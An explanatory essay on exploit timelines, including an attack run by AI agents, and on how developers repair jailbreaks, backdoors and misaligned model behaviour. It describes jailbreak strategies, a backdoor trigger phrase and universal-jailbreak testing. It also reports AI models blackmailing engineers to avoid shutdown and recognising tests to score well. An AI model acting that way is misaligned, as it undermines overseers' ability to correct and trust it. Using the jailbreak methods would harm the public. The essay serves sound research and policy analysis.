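At 14:44 UTC on 31 August, four days after the advisory, the attacker set up an empty workspace and downloaded the advisory and the software from before and after the patch. By 15:54, the AI agents were comparing the two versions and developing exploits, which they tested on patched and unpatched servers. At 16:04, a prompt for the attacker's permission to continue appeared. In parallel, the agents built a list of possible targets and a practice network with the vulnerable software on it. At 18:39, just under four hours after the attacker set up the workspace, the agents took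 over a real server in Australia. A little over two hours later, the attacker had full administrative control of the victim's network.

After an overnight pause, the attacker launched the main campaign at 08:30 on 1 September with hundreds of AI agents, and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The number reached 78 within the first hour. That afternoon, the agents found and fixed a bug in one of the attacker's tools without help. The last break-in that GreyNoise recorded came at 15:45 on 2 September, about 31 hours after the launch. By then the attacker had compromised at least 440 servers. GreyNoise identified 395 of the organisations that ran them, in 48 countries. Schools, universities and other educational organisations ran 204 of the servers.

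Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* supports this account with the attacker's own working files, which Blackpoint found on an exposed server. The files include timestamped notes on completed work, obstacles and next ideas, like those a programming agent keeps for itself. They cover the project from the first research through failed attempts to repeated new waves.

The attack started four days after the patch, so any organisation that installed it over the weekend was safe from this attacker. An organisation working at Moody's median of 87 days would have been vulnerable for the entire campaign and most of the following three months. The four-day delay was luck, because nothing in GreyNoise's timeline required it. The work took four hours and could have started on the evening of 27 August, so a plan that relies on patching within four days works only if attackers are slow to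 start.

The attacker collected login credentials from 280 of the 440 servers, but GreyNoise could confirm that it gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, which took between five and 144 minutes. The number is low partly because, in many of the other cases, the attacker had not yet followed up when GreyNoise last observed it. A filter run by the internet company Cloudflare blocked the attack on at least one server, and GreyNoise concludes that conventional hardening still works against AI agents.

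The agents also failed to follow the attacker's instruction to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa. GreyNoise counted nine victims in South Africa, five in Brazil and one in China.

### PHP2Shell, October 2026

The PHP flaws that Whittaker describes looked far more dangerous. They had been in the language for more than a decade, and they allowed a stranger to take over a server without a password. Earlier in 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, had built working exploits for them and told the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the language. During a months-long embargo, the biggest web hosts received the patches before everyone else. The patches for the two flaws, by then named PHP2Shell, became public on 21 October.

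Several companies watched the release through decoy servers, and the order of events is unusually well documented. Moses writes on Amazon's security blog that the company's security team later found an exploitation attempt in its records from 17 October. The attempt came through a commercial anonymity service, so the sender is unknown. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) give the timing in hours.

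| Time (UTC) | Event | Relative to publication |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October, 21:03 | The PHP project reserves identifiers for the two flaws | almost 9 days before |
| 17 October | An exploitation attempt reaches an Amazon decoy | 4 days before |
| 20 October, 21:57 | The first suspicious request reaches OffSeq's decoys | 16 hours before |
| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise records its first related activity | 5 hours before |
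| 21 October, 13:48 | The first of the two flaws appears in the public catalogue | – |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to its list of exploited flaws | 5 days after |
| 28 October, 05:14 | An attacker first succeeds against a GreyNoise decoy | 6 days 15 hours after |

The table gives three different times to exploit, depending on what counts as exploitation. If an attempt counts, the time is −4 days. If exploitation is dated from the flaw's appearance on CISA's list, as Rapid7 does, the time is five days, which is also the median for 2025. The first successful attack on GreyNoise's decoys came almost a week after publication. A statistician could therefore count the same event as evidence that attackers beat the patch or that defenders had several days to spare.

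It is unclear how the first attacker knew of the flaws. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers either stole the details or found the bugs independently. OffSeq reports that word of the flaws leaked before the patch, which could explain the activity in the last hours, but not necessarily the attempt four days earlier.

Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell multiplied after publication. *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare had counted millions by 22 October, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked so far. The scare still led banks in Japan to go offline.

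Four days later there was still no sign of the expected wave of attacks. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, a research group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, with the busiest hour so far on the morning of 26 October. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had seen 35 attacks succeed against decoys that he had deliberately made easier to exploit. On 23 October Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but it withdrew the statement two days later because it couldn't confirm how the intruder had got in.

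Although there was no mass attack, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that China-linked hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries, including in a network linked to the US government. Decoys scattered across the internet are least likely to catch quiet attacks on chosen targets. GreyNoise's count on the same day was two successes and more than 209,000 attempts. That ratio should not be read as a success rate, because attackers sent many requests blindly and an attack can succeed only on a decoy that has the flaw.

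By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. At least two explanations for the mild outcome are possible, and they support different answers. Whittaker credits the embargo, which largely held and let the largest hosts patch before most attackers knew what to look for. If the embargo was decisive, the alarm and the months of preparation were justified. Whittaker also says that defenders were lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. If luck was decisive, the same preparation might fail against an easier flaw. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, because the largest hosts had their patches while attackers were still struggling to make their exploits work.

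The difficulty was probably temporary. By late October, the security company Trail of Bits had built but not released an exploit that its chief executive, Dan Guido, described as "production-grade", able to work against ordinary server configurations under load. Other people can presumably build one too, and there will be vulnerable servers to attack for some time. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and at the end of October Whittaker reported that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched.

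## How fixing a model differs from patching a program

Every owner of a PHP server has to install the patch, and organisations take weeks or months to do so. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers only has to update those servers, and every user's next request then goes to the corrected version. The company loses this advantage when customers run their own copies, as they do with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

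Attackers also learn less from the fix. The PaperCut attacker could compare the software from before and after the patch, but users of a hosted model never receive a copy of either version. Attackers can still retry an old jailbreak, so they quickly find out that something has changed and can start looking for a way around it.

In other respects a model is harder to repair. One added line made the clinic booking program always turn away strangers. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters adjusted together in training, and no single one contains a rule about impersonating banks. If the model refuses to write a fake message from a bank but writes it as a line in a play, its developer can make this trick less likely to work. But the developer usually can't show that all other wordings will fail, and the change may also affect people writing ordinary plays.

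### From a new instruction to a new model

Developers can change a model's behavior in several ways. They rarely publish how long each one takes, so any estimate is partly a guess based on the work involved.

Changing the instructions needs the least work. Most hosted models receive a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. The developer can add a sentence telling the model not to write messages in a bank's name, even in fiction. They then test it on the known bad requests and some ordinary ones, and switch it on for everyone. The model doesn't need retraining, so this may take only a few hours, mostly for testing. But a general instruction may achieve little. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) put "Generate safe responses" in front of prompts that tend to draw toxic language from a model, and toxicity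 fell only slightly.

Their own method replaces the written instruction with a learned one. A model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers before processing it. The patch consists of 50 extra lists placed before the user's text. Training adjusts only these lists, not the model's own parameters. It first teaches the patched model to imitate a safer model's answers, then to favor those answers over the original model's. For a version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, the patch adds about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the parameter count.

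Arif and colleagues tested such patches against toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests in several families of open models. The patched models came close to the safer ones they imitated, and the toxicity patches also worked on a second set of prompts not used in training. But the method needs a safer model to copy, so someone must already have solved the problem. It is also designed for customers to apply the patch to their own copies, which brings back the installation delay.

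A developer can also leave the model unchanged and retrain its safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. To deal with a new jailbreak, the developer collects examples, has another model write imitations of them, retrains the classifier on both along with harmless requests, sets how suspicious a request must look to be blocked, and deploys the new version. Training a small classifier takes little compute, so finding the examples and testing the result probably take longer. A retrained classifier can stop a whole class of requests, but the model will still answer anything that gets through.

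Steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of internal numbers it produces while processing a request. Researchers compare the activations for requests that the model refuses with those for requests that it answers, and the difference gives them a direction associated with refusal. Adding that direction to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse. Researchers can apply the direction as soon as they have it, but doing so can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

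Further training changes the model's parameters. The developer collects examples of the desired behaviour, trains the model on them, and then has to check that it still does well at everything else it did well before. The training can be quick. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents searching for training fixes to ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip. The best fixes carried over to a benchmark the agents had not worked on and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

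Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that for deception in a model with two billion parameters, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect safety score. Methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. In one run the agents made more than 150 attempts, which would have taken over three days of training if run one after another. These results are encouraging for the speed of repair, but all ten failures already had public benchmarks, so somebody had noticed each problem, defined it and built a way to measure it before the agents started.

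The slowest option is to train a new model on better data, starting from an earlier stage of training. This can correct problems that smaller changes only hide, but it can also introduce new ones. Arif and colleagues wrote in 2025 that major versions usually come out once or twice a year, so they wanted an interim fix to use between releases.

### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

A fix that blocks only the reported prompt is of little use, because the attacker can rephrase it. Even strong defences against jailbreaks had been publicly broken within hours of release, so *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a developer could block a type of jailbreak after seeing it succeed once.

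The researchers used six jailbreak strategies and a variant of each. One strategy was to write harmful requests in a simple cipher, and its variant used Morse code. Another was to tell the model to answer anything as long as it put a warning in front, and its variant added an instruction to begin with "Understood". The defender saw one successful example of each strategy but none of the variants. A language model then produced 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at many kinds of harm, and the defender retrained a classifier on them.

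Across three models that are now well out of date, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of the original strategies more than 240-fold and that of the variants more than 15-fold, while blocking hardly any more harmless requests than before. Without the imitations, about 12% of all attacks, originals and variants together, still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them. A filter built from text patterns also cut the success rate of the original strategies more than 15-fold after one example, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants.

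Even the better result would count as a failed patch in software, because about one in 16 of the variants that used to work still did. How much this matters depends on how often attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, an attacker would need 53 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier that blocks a prompt once will normally block it again. The attacker therefore has to keep changing the wording, and an account that sets off the classifier 50 times may attract the developer's attention. But a program can produce thousands of new wordings and spread them over many accounts.

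The experiment also did not measure how long a developer would take to detect a failure, which is the first step in correcting it. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after the model had given it. They warned that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design around it, and that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer can do substantial harm.

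### What a fix breaks

The booking firm had a short list of legitimate users, so it could test its fix on receptionists as well as patients. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such list and has to guess which harmless requests are similar enough to the dangerous one that the fix will disrupt them too.

In October 2026, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues tested this guess in *PatchBench*. They gave eight open models 15,314 harmful prompts, used software to filter and rank the answers, and checked the worst by hand until they had 400 confirmed failures, 50 for each model. They matched each failure with 29 similar prompts. Nineteen expressed the same harmful aim differently, with paraphrases, misspellings and translations into French and Spanish. The other ten were harmless, five with the same structure and five with the same alarming words. For the fake bank message, a harmless prompt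 with the same structure might ask for a baker's line in a play, and one with the same words might ask how banks warn customers about fake messages.

They then applied four steering methods to four small models. Before any fix, the models refused 18% to 40% of the harmful prompts and answered at least 97% of the harmless ones. Afterwards, the models refused 58.5% to 95.6% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model and the method, and answered 28.4% to 96.0% of the harmless ones.

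The results for Gemma 4B, a small Google model, show how differently the methods can behave. AST pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt, while CAST does so only when the activations match a certain pattern. AdaSteer adjusts the push to how harmful the request seems. AlphaSteer learns how hard to push, under constraints meant to protect ordinary use. The last column gives the change in the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

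| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | Change in exam score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 18.2% | 98.8% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.2 |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.0 |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.2 |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.5 |

A developer who tested only harmful prompts would rate AST and AdaSteer as equally good, although AST makes the model refuse most nearby harmless requests. Exam scores don't reliably reveal this damage. CAST lowered Gemma's exam score by half a point but its score on the harmless prompts by 22 points. On a Llama model, the exam score fell by 0.07 points and the harmless-prompt score by 26. With AlphaSteer, Gemma still answered nearly all the nearby harmless prompts, but its exam score fell by ten points.

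These figures probably overstate the damage that a large developer would accept. The main tests covered only small open models and one kind of fix, and Canesse and colleagues deliberately chose the clearest failures. A classifier can disrupt ordinary users far less, as the 2024 experiment found, though Peng and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only among general user requests, not among those that closely resembled the attacks. Each fix may do little damage alone, but a model in public use may need hundreds, and Canesse and colleagues leave open how the damage adds up.

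A developer in a hurry can stop an exploit quickly by blocking too much. Refusing every request that mentions a bank would end the fake bank messages within minutes, but it would also block harmless requests, and complaints would then force the developer to start again. A short repair time therefore means little unless the developer also reports how the fix affected harmless requests.

### Removing a symptom or its cause

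Fixes can also fail because the developer misunderstands the problem. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) study models with a backdoor, a secret trigger that an attacker has planted through the training data to switch off the model's safeguards. In one example, the phrase "current year: 2026" is the trigger, and it precedes a request for advice on hunting endangered jaguars. A developer who receives only this report might train the model to refuse questions about hunting jaguars, but the phrase would still switch off the safeguards for other harmful requests.

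Gao and colleagues instead find the trigger by measuring how strongly the unsafe answer depended on each word of the reported prompt. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests whether or not the trigger is present. Their method neutralised the backdoors they tested while keeping the models useful. But a backdoor is about the closest a model comes to having a faulty line of code, and its cause can be found because somebody put it there.

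Misaligned behaviour seldom has such a simple cause. Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this. The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, which was to generate thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 answers in which it behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes fell only from 22% to 15%.

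Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well lowered the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling this material, to about 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%. The researchers then tried conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Training on three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as training on the 85 million, although the conversations looked much less like the tests. The quality of the reasoning in the answers again mattered most. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

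The difference was larger in automated audits that went beyond these tests, where training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour and the model trained on advice did best on the overall measure. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. They still consider it sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, but they saw blackmail as a sign of a broader problem.

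Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the risk. Anthropic had trained it on test-like dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model to benefit from the broader methods. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers weakened its internal signal for being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Training on test-like cases may have taught the model to recognise tests, which would help explain both results.

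A developer can't tell from the training examples alone how far a fix will generalize. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers trained two models on sets of documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One set attributed them to a concern for affordability and the other to pro-American values. The researchers then trained both models on identical examples of those preferences, and each model generalized from them to the value in its own documents.

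The advice conversations show that a fix for misaligned behaviour can generalize well beyond its training examples, but not that fixes usually do. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models and has recently put much effort into tracing the causes of misbehaviour. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found their best methods after trying many sets of training data on one well-studied failure. They also caution that a score of 0% on their tests does not guarantee safety elsewhere. A developer facing a new failure has to repeat that search before knowing whether a fix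 will generalize.

### When a partial fix counts as a fix

The booking program was fixed once the clinic had installed a working patch. Fixing a model has no such endpoint unless its developer defines one. A workable definition would be that the fix is complete when a class of harmful requests succeeds less often than a stated rate and the model still answers a stated share of similar harmless requests. The developer would measure the success rate on variants of the harmful requests that were not used to build the fix. The same failure then has several repair times. A developer might block the exact prompt within an hour, stop most of its variations within a week, and need a new model to remove the tendency behind them.

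More harm can occur after a partial fix is released than during the wait for it. Suppose a jailbreak does harm at a steady rate, the fix takes one day, and the model then stays in use for another 90 days. If the fix cuts the harm 15-fold, as the 2024 classifier cut the success of unseen variants, those 90 days bring as much harm as six days without a fix. If it cuts the harm 240-fold, they bring about nine hours' worth. Releasing the weaker fix within an hour would prevent less than a day's worth of harm, while broadening it to achieve the 240-fold cut would prevent more than five and a half days' worth. It therefore makes sense to put a crude block in place quickly and keep working on a better one, as administrators do when they filter traffic to a server they can't patch yet.

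The steady rate is a simplification. Some attackers give up when most of their attempts fail, which makes a partial fix more effective than calculated. Others share the one wording that still works. The harm can then return to its old level, and the developer has to start the repair again.

A developer may not know the true rate of the misaligned behaviour it is trying to reduce. With a target of 1%, Sonnet 4.5 would have looked repaired on Anthropic's ordinary tests, but not once researchers had weakened its ability to recognise tests. Repair time should therefore be counted until the improvement holds in situations unlike the training. For the blackmail problem, that did not happen until a later model.

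If a single successful attack would be ruinous, a partial fix delays the danger but doesn't end it. Cutting each attempt's chance of success 15-fold makes the average wait for the first success 15 times longer, as long as attackers keep trying at the same pace. If they use automation to try 15 times as often, the average wait is as short as it was before the fix.

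## How long jailbreaks take to find and to close

The value of a partial fix depends on how long the next jailbreak takes to find. The best public figures on this come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the safeguards on new models by attacking them, often working with the developer. AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says it found one in every system it tested. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similarly capable models with no safeguards.

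Some safeguards have become much harder to beat. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the earlier model. On the later one, the expert had to develop a new attack, which took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

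The improvement to seven hours keeps out people who copy an attack from the internet and give up when it fails. It does much less to stop a trained person who is serious about building a weapon, because one working day spent on the jailbreak is a small part of that project.

Expert time is also an imprecise measure. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls it "pretty rough", although his own team at AISI uses it. It can overstate the danger because AISI's testers often have advantages that a criminal lacks. In 2025 OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by the end of this work, developing a universal attack on the biological safeguards set off a large number of warnings. An ordinary user would probably have been banned before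 finishing. Expert time can also understate the danger, because once one person has developed an attack, others can copy it.

The time it takes to find a jailbreak varies widely, even among recent models. On one model, Davies's team took about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes to find one for other kinds of harmful request. When they attacked different companies' latest models, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. AISI attributes these gaps mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences. More capable models are not much safer by default. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

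### Tests in 2026

Later tests focused on hacking. In spring 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had identified for the test. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

That summer the two organisations tested GPT-5.6 in rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tried again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and did not appear to make the model less capable. AISI's testers could again see the monitor's reasoning, and knew the exact wording of its rules. Before the launch, OpenAI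 worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had found, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

| Model | Type of request | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Leading model released six months later | Biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| A recent model in 2025 | Biological misuse | about 5 hours |
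| The same model | Other harmful requests | about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Hacking | often within hours |

In September OpenAI reported better results for GPT-6 Astra. On a fixed set of jailbreak attempts involving high-risk biology, the defence succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous family. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which covered how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocked and whether it made the model less capable. But OpenAI also ran its own searches, with access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. It found new jailbreaks that yielded help with developing exploits, and then took measures against them. The private testers' failure to find a serious jailbreak therefore suggests that outsiders would find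 it hard to do so, but it is weak evidence that none exists.

The time experts need to find a jailbreak may become less relevant as attackers automate the search. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But computing power alone does not guarantee a strong jailbreak. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100 chip. An attacker using the best jailbreak from that search could complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks before OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and none afterwards. AISI's testers apparently found more powerful jailbreaks in hours.

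### How long developers take

One of the shortest published repair times is for ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found two flaws in it. An attacker could have used them to take control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.

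CAISI at first thought OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then got around the protections by combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked about half the time. CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Part of the attack relied on ordinary software flaws, which an engineer can close by changing code. The case is better evidence of how fast a developer can respond to a complete report from a trusted partner than of how fast it can change a model's behaviour.

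AISI worked with OpenAI on biological safeguards between May and August 2025 and found more than a dozen flaws. The two teams met about once a week. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI did not say how long it took to fix any single flaw. The weekly meetings suggest that many fixes took days or weeks, though a difficult flaw could have stayed open through several meetings.

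Four private testing organisations got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch. It published the system card on 9 July, so no repair can have taken much more than five weeks. The model was not yet broadly available during these repairs, so a slow fix exposed far fewer people than it would have after launch.

Developers do not always respond to reports of jailbreaks. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety research organisation MATS, emailed xAI, the maker of the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that he received only an automated reply. The company, now called SpaceXAI,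 may have fixed the flaw, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know. Futurism reports that two other researchers, Fire and Rokach, warned several developers about a universal jailbreak. Some did not respond, and others replied that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting flaws.

Averaging these cases would be misleading. Nobody keeps a public register of when jailbreaks are reported and fixed, so a case usually becomes known because someone has a reason to publicise it. OpenAI described the one-day repair in an article about successful cooperation with governments, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave used the automated reply to argue that reporting is broken. Both accounts can be accurate even if most reports get a slower response than the one OpenAI described and a better one than an automated reply.

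The published repair times also start when a jailbreak is reported, so, as with software flaws, they leave out any earlier period when a criminal already knew about it. A developer with a one-day repair time therefore depends on a friendly tester finding the jailbreak before a criminal does. Testing before launch lets friendly testers search first, but AISI expected to find more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and after launch anyone can look for them.

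### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic has given a much fuller account of one repair. On Tuesday 9 June 2026 it released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. In the month before launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

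Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past these safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of Amazon's report, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

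Anthropic tried Amazon's examples on other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier anyway. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders cannot tell how much the fix affects ordinary users. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique and does not show how well the classifier blocks variants.

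On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The group included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

Anthropic has not said when it finished the classifier, so it is hard to separate the time spent on engineering from the time spent on negotiation. The two overlapped, and some of the same people may have worked on both. Willison passed on a report that Anthropic's head of safeguards and the leader of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, were meeting the Commerce Department in Washington. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet the government cleared it for selected users four days before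 it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which suggests that the classifier was not the only thing holding up approval. The government was evidently also deciding whom to trust with the model. Retraining a classifier against a known technique is usually quick, so the engineering probably took well under 19 days.

Users could exploit the flaw for about three days, from Fable 5's release to its suspension. Nobody could misuse the model during the 19 days it was switched off, but customers could not use it either, including those who wanted it to find and repair flaws in their own software.

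### Was the order justified?

The government had good reasons to worry before it had seen Anthropic's tests. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, stressed how quickly people got past them. An official who read Amazon's report on 12 June could not know whether the technique worked only on minor tasks or could, with a small change, unlock the rest of the model's abilities. It is reasonable to stop access first and investigate afterwards if the possible loss is severe enough.

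Bove cites a Politico report that, besides issuing the order, the government had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* mentions reports that concern about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also influenced the administration.

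Many security specialists thought the order did more harm than the jailbreak. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, told Axios that what Amazon found did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen a copy of the findings and wrote that the prompts were designed to support defensive work. She also argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the new classifier's extra refusals suggest she was at least partly right.

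Anthropic's tests are strong evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. If weaker models can find the vulnerabilities in a test, the test cannot show whether the same prompts would have helped Fable 5 find harder ones. Anthropic states that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but outsiders would need the full evidence to check this. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

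Anthropic also called the behaviour in the report routine defensive work. This is easier to accept for the vulnerabilities than for the exploit demonstration, since Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. Security teams often write such demonstrations to understand and fix a flaw, as Axios notes, but attackers can use the same code.

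### The safety margin

Anthropic regards the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor because they only got past blocks in what it calls a safety margin. This margin consists of the many requests that are probably harmless but that its classifiers deliberately block because they don't look clearly safe.

For example, suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for suspicion, harmful requests score 70 or more, and a jailbreak lowers a request's score by 20 points. If the classifier blocks requests that score 70 or more, a harmful request that would normally score 75 gets through with a score of 55. Lowering the threshold to 40 would block it. The jailbreak would then help only with requests that normally score between 40 and 60, which are probably harmless. To get any harmful request through, it would have to lower the score by more than 30 points.

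A margin gives the developer time. When someone gets a request in the margin past the classifier, the developer learns of a weakness and can repair it before anyone turns it into something more dangerous. But the classifier also refuses people's harmless requests that score between 40 and 70, even when nobody is attacking. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model and expected users to find it frustrating.

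Under the published list, the classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk activities that both attackers and defenders carry out, such as breaking into a network to test it. They should allow plainly defensive work, such as debugging or installing patches. A third group of lower-risk activities falls between these, including searching for vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many requests in this group but blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin.

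The margin saves time only if everyone accepts that some jailbreaks will reach into it. In June the government treated one such case as a national security matter, and Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocks harmless requests more often. If every minor jailbreak leads to the same response, the model will become less and less useful for ordinary programming, even though the most dangerous requests were blocked all along.

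### Grading a jailbreak

The trouble in June arose partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four questions.

| Question | Low score | High score |
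|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to an attacker's abilities? | Existing tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
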